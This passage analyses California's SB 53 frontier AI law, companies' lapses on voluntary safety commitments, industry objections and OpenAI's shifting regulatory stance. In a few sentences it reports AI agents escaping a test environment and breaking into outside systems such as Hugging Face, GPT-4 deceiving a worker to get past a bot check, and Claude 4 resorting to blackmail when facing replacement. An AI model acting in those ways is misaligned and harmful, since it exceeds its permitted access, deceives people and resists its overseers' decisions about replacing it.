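Wiener told the podcast's hosts that company chiefs had gone to Congress, the White House and Seoul to promise safety testing. When he tried to put that into law, he said, "now they all hate that". A year earlier, Saunders and Kokotajlo had written that OpenAI's opposition to requirements "most of which OpenAI claims to voluntarily commit to" raised questions about how strong those commitments were.

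Supporters argue that a company that sincerely means to keep a promise should not mind a law requiring it to. This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on a lapse, but it is weak when applied to SB 1047, which went well beyond the promises. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to submit to outside audits. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Wiener himself called it "a liability law". A company can intend to test its models and still object to paying a large penalty if a test misses something.

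"They all" was also an exaggeration. Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes to SB 1047 and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial and presented "a feasible compliance burden". Wiener's challenge is stronger against opponents of SB 53, which imposes no new liability for harm, but by then he was mostly asking companies to agree with him, and one did.

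### The codification argument

The case for codification starts from compliance:

1. The leading developers already publish safety frameworks and test results, or have promised to.
2. A law that requires the same will therefore cost them little.
3. Without a law, a developer that skips these measures gains an advantage, and the others may feel pressure to skip them too.
4. A law that holds every large developer to the same standard removes the advantage.

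The first two steps answer the objection that regulation is a burden, but they give no reason to regulate. That reason has to come from the third step, because a law achieves nothing if it only requires what everyone already does and will keep doing.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also used this argument. In the letter that listed their complaints, they told the governor that AI developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed" to SB 1047's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. They said the bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping these commitments, and "hold them accountable if they don't". This understated how far the bill went beyond the commitments, since it also included audits and penalties.

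A year later, supporters' main argument had become that the law would codify voluntary commitments. SB 53's three sponsors (the Secure AI Project, Encode and Economic Security California Action) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter on 7 August 2025, which 34 people signed (Encode, 2025). The sponsors described the duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework as "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made", and linked to the Seoul text. They called the requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

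The sponsors' claim that large companies were already voluntarily exceeding the bill's requirements was not quite true at the time. The version they were supporting still required outside audits from 2030. Three weeks earlier, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had acknowledged concerns that the market for AI audits was underdeveloped, and had delayed the audits for that reason. Large companies could hardly have been exceeding a requirement that auditors were not yet ready to meet. When legislators dropped the audits in September, they made the sponsors' description of the bill more accurate but weakened the argument based on companies' failures.

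The letter cites no lapses, which is surprising given who signed it. Tyler Johnston signed for the Midas Project, which in February had accused most of the original Seoul signatories of falling short of the same text the letter linked to. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had catalogued weak compliance with the White House commitments, signed for AI Lab Watch. Kokotajlo signed too, now for a research group called the AI Futures Project. The sponsors' only complaint about current arrangements was that companies managing severe risks were not required to inform the public or report serious incidents. That complaint would stand even if every company had kept every promise, because it is about a missing law.

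Senator Scott Wiener made the same case after the legislature passed the bill. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from his office, states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". In the same document, Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, likewise spoke of "building on AI companies' voluntary commitments". Wiener also said that the bill would make the commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Enforcement matters only if somebody might not comply, so the word "codifies" leaves room for the argument from failure without accusing anyone.

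### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic's support for the bill was the strongest evidence for the codification argument. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that the testing and disclosure in the bill were "something that Anthropic actually already does". Sponsors have an incentive to say that their bill would cost companies little, so a company that would have to comply with it is more believable on that point, at least about its own costs.

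Anthropic told the legislature in a letter that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" (reprinted in the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It gave its own Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards as examples, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It did not mention Meta or xAI, or that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card less than six months before.

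Anthropic then added a step missing from the argument in the sponsors' August letter. It wrote that without the law, competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure work, and that the law would let them compete on "a level playing field" while remaining transparent.

Anthropic stood to gain from this, since a company that already pays for safety tests and long system cards is better off if its rivals have to pay for them too. Its argument could still be sound, and the clause on rivals in OpenAI's revised framework had already given it some support. But Anthropic cited neither that clause nor any other example. It wrote about what companies "could" do, so legislators had to take the danger on trust or find evidence elsewhere.

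Anthropic's remedy also directly addresses only part of the danger it describes. The danger is that companies will cut back both safety and disclosure, but the remedy is only that they will remain transparent. SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework in public. Anthropic could answer that companies are less likely to do in public what they would be embarrassed to explain. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the one that opens the passage.

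### How far the two arguments fit together

A law adds little burden to the extent that a company already does what it requires, so it cannot both be a light burden on a company and greatly improve that company's conduct at the same time. Supporters can consistently make both arguments if they concern different companies, or the same company at different times.

Companies' practices differed in 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as requiring a few powerful companies to publish the safety policies and model cards that most already share, "albeit inconsistently". The Assembly committee noted in both its analyses that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which could mislead people about which models are safer. A duty to publish a safety report on release would have required something new of xAI, which released Grok 4 without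 one, but would have changed very little for Anthropic. Supporters can therefore argue both that the duty is needed and that it is a light burden for some companies, but not that it is light for every large company.

The sponsors came close to claiming this when they called the requirements minimal compared with what "companies" do, without saying which companies. They could have written, more accurately, that the burden was small for developers that kept their promises and larger for those that did not. That would also have joined the two arguments.

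The two arguments are also compatible if companies' practices change over time. Anthropic argued that if good practice depends on commercial conditions, a company may comply today and stop when a rival pulls ahead. On this view, today's compliance is a reason to legislate quickly, while companies would still have to change little. This is harder to test than the claim that practice is uneven, because it predicts lapses that have not happened yet. The lapses of 2025 are relevant mainly as signs of a trend, and a handful of episodes at four or five companies is weak evidence of one.

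The arguments do conflict where the promises were too loose to begin with. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer in 2024 that companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". If he was right, the promises themselves were partly at fault, and a law that copies them will have the same weakness. The argument from failure therefore supports a law that goes further than the promises did, but supporters can claim that codification has a low cost only if the law goes no further.

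SB 53 falls between these positions, closer to the promises. It adds a deadline to the reporting promise by requiring developers to publish the report before or at release, which would have settled the argument over Google's 22 days. It also requires large developers to follow their frameworks or face a fine. In these respects, the sponsors undersold their bill by calling it minimal. But each company still writes its own framework, including the thresholds.

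Wiener said on the podcast that a developer that decides not to have a proper safety policy would have to admit this publicly, and "there will be blowback". He agreed with Frazier and colleagues, who had suggested that embarrassment would discipline such a company. But the argument from failure rests on the claim that embarrassment is too weak. Reporters and campaigners had embarrassed xAI several times in 2025, and it still took until August to publish thresholds. The fine strengthens the incentive only where a company has made a definite commitment, so the law may reward vague frameworks, which are hard to violate.

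### Why the letters left the lapses out

Encode's coalition left the companies' record on their AI promises out of both its main letters on SB 53. In the second, sent to Newsom on 24 September 2025, 23 organisations, many of them concerned with children, argued instead from the failure of social media (Encode, 2025). They wrote that companies had "promised to connect us" and had harmed a generation of young people while policymakers looked on, and that "the same companies" now lead the race to build advanced AI.

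That comparison fits Meta and Google, which run large social platforms, but it does not fit Anthropic, and OpenAI became known for a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about AI developers than the Gemini or Grok episodes would have been, though it may well have been a stronger appeal to a governor, since far more voters have worried about children's phone use than about model cards.

The coalition reused much of its August text for the September letter. The paragraph on safety frameworks is nearly the same in both, but the September letter omits the sentence about voluntary commitments. Presumably the coalition cut that sentence because it gave technology companies credit, while the letter focused on their failures.

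The coalition supporting the bill also omitted part of a sentence from the report by Newsom's expert group. In the version the Assembly committee quoted in July, the experts warned that some actions may pose a risk and violate company policy without breaking any law. Their example was "releasing a model without following the protocol laid out in a company's safety policy". In both letters, the coalition replaced this example with an ellipsis, perhaps to save space, although it was the part of the sentence that came closest to describing a lapse.

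The coalition did not explain these choices, but the most obvious explanation is the audience. The August letter went to the committee that examines what a bill will cost, and its second paragraph was about the state's expenses. The word "minimal" addressed the committee's concern about cost, which a list of Google's delays would not have done.

Newsom's veto gave supporters another reason not to rely on companies' lapses. He had asked for a policy based on evidence, by which he meant an analysis of AI systems and what they can do. Proof that a company published a document late is evidence about the company. His expert group then recommended transparency without endorsing a bill, and the safest way to win his signature was to quote its recommendations. Both letters go through them one by one. In a release published by Encode, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also appealed to the report's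 "growing consensus for the importance of transparency". Helen Toner of Georgetown University similarly told NBC that transparency was among the AI policy ideas "with the most consensus behind it".

Accusations also invite rebuttals. If the coalition had written that Google broke its Seoul commitments, the hearing would have turned into an argument about what the commitments required. But no company could deny having made them. An early draft of SB 53's findings relied on that safer point, with a statement that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to safety protocols and to publishing risk assessments.

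Supporters may also have wanted to keep the companies friendly, or at least neutral. Wiener represents San Francisco, where many of his constituents work for AI developers, and he said on the podcast that the fight over SB 1047 had lost him some supporters. A letter listing lapses would have had to name Google and OpenAI, and would have seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's assurance that both followed good practice.

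A later statement makes this last explanation less convincing as the main one. On 4 September 2026, Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent checks on whether they do (Wiener, Bores and Didech, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). This time they needed the companies' consent, because they were proposing an agreement, not a bill. Yet their release named OpenAI and referred to new reports that its agents had got round safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

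## The industry's case against the laws

Google, OpenAI and xAI defended themselves when journalists asked about particular lapses, but in the California legislature the industry argued about other things. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted opponents' letters at length in its July and September 2025 analyses of SB 53. No opponent mentions a missed promise in the quoted passages.

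Opponents had little reason to address developers' safety records, because the supporters' letters had not accused any developer of breaking its word about AI safety. They could discuss the bill's costs, scope and penalties instead. Their silence on the lapses is not an admission that the lapses happened.

One objection did bear on the record of safety lapses. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) asked the legislature to drop the new transparency report and let developers rely on "existing transparency practices such as model cards", with the law requiring only a high-level summary of a model's tests and of any outside assessments. This used the codification argument against the new report, since a further document would be wasted effort if companies already publish model cards. But the existing practice had failed that spring, when Google released Gemini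 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card. The final bill let a model card count as the report, so the remaining dispute was about how much the card had to contain and what the penalty should be for publishing it late.

### Who opposed SB 53

At the July hearing, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. By September, three more business groups opposed it outright. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions since the latest amendments.

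Neither list of opponents includes an individual AI developer, and Anthropic registered its support between the two hearings. The associations' letters are poor evidence of any one company's view, because the companies in each association compete with one another. The CalChamber coalition acknowledged "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against giving anyone a competitive advantage.

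### Late documents and paperwork errors

In September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote that SB 53 "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They asked for a right to cure of at least 60 days and for enforcement to focus on material failures.

There is a good case for a right to cure, which lets a company fix a violation before it is penalized. A company that tests a model thoroughly but posts the report two days late has endangered nobody. A transparency law exists to get documents published, and a right to cure achieves that without a lawsuit. Heavy fines for small faults would also give companies more reason to write vague safety frameworks.

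The $1 million is the maximum fine for each violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. Still, the associations had a real grievance. The July amendments had capped the fine for an unknowing, harmless violation at $10,000 and given a company 30 days to cure its first one. The September text lowered the maximum fine but dropped both protections, so a company that accidentally filed late could face a larger fine than before.

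Supporters can reply that lateness is a substantive failure under a law about disclosure. A 60-day right to cure would have excused Google's 22-day delay, even if the period had begun on the day of release. Under the July draft, the period would have begun only when the Attorney General notified the company, so xAI could have escaped a fine for its 102-day delay if the notice had taken six weeks to arrive.

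The July draft was a sensible compromise because it excused only unknowing violations. Google knew that it had published no model card, and told a reporter why. Its only possible excuse under the draft would have been that it did not know the law required one.

The associations also complained that a company might not have all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The bill already dealt with this by starting the 15 days when the incident is discovered, requiring only a few items and "a short and plain statement", and letting the developer amend the report later.

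### Hypothetical risks

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that SB 53 would make companies prepare for things that had not happened. Its July letter described a model's escape from human control as a "highly abstract" risk and complained that developers would have to document "every conceivable misuse scenario". It argued that this would take time and money away from "actual, demonstrable harms". A company's safety staff have limited time, and describing hypothetical disasters leaves them less of it to deal with the fraud that users already commit. Vague definitions make this worse, because a company that cannot tell which risks count may feel obliged to document all of them.

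But the association overstated what the bill required. A developer had to describe its own procedures for catastrophic risks, and could explain why some of its models posed none. The association also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which had been in SB 1047. The July text of SB 53 instead used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Few start-ups train models on that scale, and at the same hearing the committee added a minimum revenue of $100 million to spare them.

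The committee's staff quoted Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which says that early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The bill's sponsors added that the developers "themselves warn" of serious risks from their systems.

The staff had two such warnings available in the report by Newsom's expert group. Google had written in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Companies have a commercial reason to describe their products as powerful, so these statements are not conclusive. But Google released the model to the public before the model card containing its warning existed, which answers the paperwork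 argument better than anything in the supporters' letters.

After the events of 2026, opponents of the laws can no longer call loss of control over a model hypothetical. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Opponents can still call a catastrophe hypothetical, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

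### Small developers and DeepSeek

The CalChamber coalition argued that SB 53 was wrong to base its thresholds on company size, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a small company can build a dangerous one. The coalition's example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rival those of much larger developers. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, and his expert group warned that thresholds based on company size "may inadvertently ignore key players".

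This objection is right that the law has a gap. Under the final bill, a developer that passes the computing threshold but has no more than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but its transparency report can be little more than a product description, with the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A developer below the computing threshold has no duties. DeepSeek would therefore be exempt, whatever its revenue, if it trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

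Supporters had conceded part of this, acknowledging in the bill's draft findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation might then be necessary. The September text also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year.

The coalition's other demands made the gap harder to close. The coalition predicted that a fixed computing threshold would soon be obsolete, but it opposed letting the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer because it wanted the legislature to keep deciding who the law covers. It preferred a test based on capabilities, perhaps tied to national or international benchmarks that did not yet exist.

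Other opponents wanted to protect small companies. Chamber of Progress feared the law would hurt start-ups, and OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt them. Applying the law only to developers of models with dangerous capabilities could in principle satisfy everyone, but every small developer would then have to test its models to find out whether the law covered it, which is a considerable burden in itself.

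If dangerous small developers escape the law, that is a reason to extend it to them, not to free large companies such as Google or OpenAI from a duty to keep their promises.

### Trade secrets and security

The July version of SB 53 required developers to describe their safety procedures "in specific detail", including how they protect unreleased model weights. The CalChamber coalition compared this to a bank posting online its camera locations, its guards' routines and the times it empties the vault. Chamber of Progress added that attackers could exploit the weaknesses companies disclosed, and that even explaining a redaction might reveal sensitive information.

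The comparison was fair as applied to the word "detail", which the legislature then softened. The bill also allowed companies to redact what they needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they described and justified each redaction as far as they safely could. By September, the coalition had turned to the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must send to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. It warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them. The bill keeps the summaries out of public records and limits which officials may read them, but the worry remains reasonable because those rules would not stop a competent hacker.

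The coalition also wanted to remove the duty to justify redactions. That would have gone too far, because readers cannot tell whether an unexplained redaction hides a security measure or a test the company never ran. The public had already faced the same problem when Google did not say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the same July letter, the coalition also wrote that a developer "should not become beholden" to a safety technique it had published if a better one came along. This is the best argument against making companies follow their own frameworks, because a rule meant to stop them from weakening their safeguards could also slow improvements. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting a developer change its framework at any time, though this also helps a company that wants to weaken its safeguards.

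### Existing protection for whistleblowers

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that California already protected employees who report wrongdoing, and that AI did not need "a special, one-off standard". They cited the state's rules on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Existing law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, so employers and employees can tell which reports are covered. SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", and engineers working on new technology can honestly disagree about what counts as one.

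The expert group's example of a company that ignores its own safety policy shows the problem with a line drawn at illegal acts. An employee who reported GPT-4's early use in India might not have been reporting anything illegal.

The associations could have replied that the state's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who tells the authorities that a large developer is ignoring its published framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal. They did not make this argument in the passages the committee reprinted. The special rules would then matter mainly for dangers that violate neither the law nor the framework. Those cases are the hardest to define, but they are also where employees most need protection, since a vague framework may not forbid the conduct at all.

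### The patchwork argument

In a letter to California's governor dated 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Announcing the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules" arising from some 1,000 bills then before state legislatures.

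Lehane did not name SB 53 or discuss whether OpenAI had kept its earlier promises. To show that OpenAI could be trusted, he said it intended to sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models. He argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American rivals. He also argued that national bodies can run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because the tests require sensitive information and national security expertise.

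He was right about the tests, but SB 53 required companies to publish what they had done themselves and did not require California to run any tests. The argument about duplication is stronger. The European Code requires much of the same work, and describing the same test in two formats does not improve safety. SB 53 partly addresses this objection. It overrides local rules on frontier models and, at least for incident reporting, lets the state accept a federal standard that is no weaker than its own, but it makes no such provision for the Code.

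In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic agreed that regulation would be better handled at the federal level, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

The record of lapses would have been most useful against Lehane's central request. He wanted California to accept developers as compliant "when they sign" a parallel framework, before anyone had checked whether they followed it. xAI had signed at Seoul and then failed to deliver a complete framework on time. Signing the EU Code means more because European law backs it. But Lehane set no minimum terms for a federal agreement, so a company could have escaped a legal duty to publish its safety work by making another promise that might not have required it to publish anything.

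### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI at first opposed state regulation. In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*, a 2024 letter to the bill's author, the company opposed the bill and said it supported federal rules. It did not back SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By the following summer, it was asking for more regulation.

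| Date | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|
| 21 August 2024 | Rejection of SB 1047, with a preference for federal regulation |
| 11 August 2025 | Recognition of the EU Code or a federal agreement in place of state requirements |
| 15 July 2026 | More state laws on the pattern of California, New York and Illinois, leading to a national standard |
| 21 August 2026 | Extension of SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation |
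| 9 September 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules, and four more California laws in the meantime |

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane (2026) again argued against a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI had used this argument a year earlier to propose that other frameworks stand in for California's requirements, but Lehane now praised the state laws as a common baseline and told other states to copy them, warning that additions would bring "policy creep". He included independent audits among the essential elements, although California had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 to satisfy opponents.

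In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. SB 53 had not required anyone to report the incident, and OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, saw a commercial advantage in the request. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that expensive safeguards could become a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he accepted that they might also be necessary. Lehane had similarly written in 2025 that large companies could bear compliance costs more easily. But as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more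 than $500 million in revenue, any such advantage would mostly be over other large companies.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He complained that frontier developers "largely set their own rules". Supporters of SB 53 had been saying this for two years, and had pointed to companies' failures as evidence. Lehane instead based his case on what AI systems might soon be able to do, and did not say that any company had broken a promise.

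He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but the company did so only after the bill became law. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, had called a similar claim in August "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had wanted to overturn most state AI laws.

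OpenAI also risked little by giving its support so late. It asked for changes to SB 53 in the last days of California's legislative session. On 9 September it endorsed four bills that the legislature had already passed. Two of them, on independent safety assessments and AI auditors, became law the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four before, and attributed the change to a "recent jump in capabilities".

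OpenAI probably made its August request because of the Hugging Face incident, since it asked for rules on that kind of conduct. But the incident cannot explain why OpenAI came to accept the state laws, because the company had praised them in July, before it disclosed the break-in.

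## California: whether the lapses shaped SB 53

The official papers behind SB 53 explain most of its clauses without mentioning a broken promise. When the legislature's staff cited a source for a clause, it was usually the report by Governor Newsom's expert group, and sometimes a document an AI company had published about its own models. Even so, several of the final duties would have covered lapses from 2025. Legislators also made two late changes that could be responses to those lapses, one to the bill's findings and one to the duty on safety frameworks.

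### From the veto to the signature

SB 1047 relied much less on companies' own rules than SB 53 does, so a company could have violated it while keeping every promise it had made. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk.

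Newsom accepted much of SB 1047's aim. In the passages of his veto message that the committee reprinted, he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe consequences. But he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, took no account of whether people would use them in high-risk settings, and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". None of these objections depends on whether companies keep their word. Saunders and Kokotajlo had sent him their list of OpenAI's failures the month before he vetoed the bill. He could have believed everything on the list and still thought SB 1047 was the wrong remedy.

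Newsom then convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. It published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June. In the passages the committee quoted, the group called for openness about risks and safeguards. It favoured mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and suggested that whistleblower protections cover more than reports of illegal acts. It also wanted outside evaluators, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology. It told legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

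The group kept gathering evidence after releasing its draft. In a passage quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, it wrote that the evidence for some risks had grown "even since the release of the draft". The final report also quoted the model cards that Google and OpenAI published in April, including the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had initially released without one. The group was therefore still working when Google released the model.

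SB 53 moved through the legislature over the same months.

| Date in 2025 | SB 53 | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| February | | xAI publishes a draft framework with blanks for its thresholds |
| 25 March | First Senate committee approves the bill, 13–0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
| 15–16 April | | OpenAI loosens its framework; Google publishes the card |
| 28 May | Senate passes the bill, 37–0 | |
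| 17 June | Expert group publishes its final report | |
| 8 July | Amended text contains the disclosure duties | xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report the same month |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee takes up amendments on audits, thresholds and graded fines | |
| Late August | | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1, a week after publishing its full framework |
| 5 September | Final amendments | |
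| 12 September | Assembly passes the bill, 45–7 | |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it | |

The bill that senators approved in May seems to have dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which summarises bills for senators, says the Assembly later added the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports. Those duties were in the text by 8 July, late enough for the spring's lapses to have influenced them. But the expert report had come out three weeks earlier and could also have influenced them, so the timing doesn't settle which did.

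Some of the ideas predate the 2025 lapses, since SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protections in 2024. But as the committee summarised it, SB 1047 set no deadline for publishing a report on each new model. If Google's delay influenced any clause of SB 53, the most obvious candidate is the duty to publish at or before release.

### What the official papers cite

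In July, the bill's draft findings mentioned only that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to measures such as safety protocols. In the enacted text reproduced by AGORA, the legislature still credits the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry best practice. But it adds that "not all developers" report consistently and sufficiently, and concludes that compulsory, standardised reporting is needed to give the public "timely and accurate information".

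Legislators added the criticism after the July hearing and no later than 5 September, probably in the last round of amendments. It refers to "frontier AI frameworks", and successive summaries of the bill in Digital Democracy, CalMatters's legislative database, suggest that this term replaced "safety and security protocols" in that round.

The legislature was softening other findings at the time. The July draft said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the final text says only that "there is concern". Legislators also removed a warning that companies' private research can create a "significant information asymmetry" between them and the public. That legislators criticized developers' reporting more strongly while making more cautious claims about the danger is the best evidence in these papers that developers' conduct mattered to them.

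But the finding doesn't mention a specific lapse. "Timely" could refer to Google's late card, and "sufficient" to the thin cards critics had complained about. The wording could equally come from the committee staff's general complaint about uneven model cards. Legislators also had a legal reason to record why voluntary disclosure was inadequate, since a company might challenge a law that forces it to publish.

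The committee's staff were more specific about the July amendments, most of which they traced to a source.

| Amendment agreed in July | Reason or source the staff gave |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous | Google's and OpenAI's model cards, as quoted in the expert report |
| Minimum revenue of $100 million for a large developer | The experts' doubts about relying on computing power alone; a figure Anthropic had proposed |
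| Notice within 24 hours of an incident that threatens lives | The shorter reporting deadline in New York's bill |
| Yearly public summary of incidents | The expert report |
| Outside audits from 2030 | The expert report; the energy industry's history; New York's bill, which the staff described as requiring audits |
| Graded fines | The bill's vague penalty clause |

The staff took the revenue figure from a post that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing, so they were evidently willing to use recent material and to name the company it came from. Their reasons don't mention any lapse, and that omission is therefore more telling than it would be in a vaguer document.

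What Google wrote in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card changed the bill. The staff concluded from Google's warning about cyberattacks and OpenAI's about biological threats that developers judge danger by thresholds, and that outsiders should be able to check a model against the same thresholds. Wiener agreed to make large developers disclose those thresholds. The staff did not mention that the card was late. Five pages later, they explained that the lightest fines would apply to harmless, unknowing violations, and gave "the late publication of a required report" as their example.

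The staff also wrote that thresholds were "ubiquitous throughout the foundation model ecosystem". But xAI had promised at Seoul to publish thresholds by February and still had not done so at the time of the July hearing. If the staff had been working from a list of lapses, they would hardly have missed this one, since it concerned the clause they were recommending.

The staff's examples of dangerous behaviour also came partly from companies' own disclosures. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model told a human worker that it was a person with impaired vision so that the worker would solve a test meant to block bots. According to Anthropic's card for Claude 4, the model resorted to blackmail in an experiment where it faced replacement. This reliance on disclosures helps explain why lapses appear so little in the analyses. Newsom had asked for evidence about AI systems, and supporters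 could get more of it from companies that published their test results than from those that withheld them.

The tobacco industry was the committee's main example of corporate misconduct. The staff took from the expert report the example of cigarette makers hiding their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and presented the transparency report as a way to prevent similar concealment. This is an argument for disclosure by every developer, regardless of what it has promised. The tobacco companies' concealment was also much worse than the known AI lapses. Google, for example, published its card late, but the card contained a warning about Google's own product.

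In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the expert group's hypothetical example of a company that ignores its own safety policy. It did not add either of two real cases that were available. Saunders and Kokotajlo had described the early use of GPT-4 in India, and xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 about two weeks before that month's hearing.

Staff reused old text, which may explain part of this omission. Much of the September analysis is the July one updated for amendments. The Senate office reprinted a statement from Wiener's office saying that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General, although by then the bill sent those reports to the Office of Emergency Services. In its own background section, the Senate office called whistleblowers the "last line of defense" when companies put profit or growth above public welfare, but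 it named no company.

The privacy committee's silence about OpenAI's exit agreements means less than its silence about Google's late card, because it left the merits of the whistleblower clauses to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Legislators may also have heard about lapses from witnesses or raised them in debate. The enacted findings mention testimony from hearings on AI, but as evidence that models are becoming more capable.

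### Which lapses the final duties would have covered

The duty to publish a transparency report at or before release would have covered Google's delay if Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro with more than 10^26 operations. Google could have argued that the model was "experimental", because under the act a developer does not "deploy" a model by sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. That defence would have been weak, since anyone could use the model. But the exception was already in the July text, and legislators did not change it. If they had been thinking of Google's excuse, they could easily have specified that a release to the general public always counts as deployment.

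The act lets the state fine only large frontier developers, not smaller companies above the computing threshold. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold, so a young developer with a rich parent company can still qualify as large.

The case of Grok Code Fast 1 most closely matches the act's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. xAI had said that its threshold for lying did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Under the act, a large developer's framework must apply to all its frontier models, whatever their purpose. The act also adds the computing power used to fine-tune a model to the power used to train the original, so a coding version of a very large model would normally be covered. xAI could still have pointed out that it had written only that it "may utilize" such thresholds, which the state could hardly enforce as a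 commitment.

xAI's unfinished February draft is a harder case. Under the act, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds. A company could argue that it met this requirement by explaining how it would choose its numbers, even if it had not yet chosen them.

The duty to publish and justify changes would not have affected OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which OpenAI made openly. The duty is also weak because a company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version. It could arguably loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have stopped, and tell the public several weeks later. The transparency report should make this harder, because the developer must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework when it releases the model. But a reader who has only the old framework might not recognise that the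 rule has changed.

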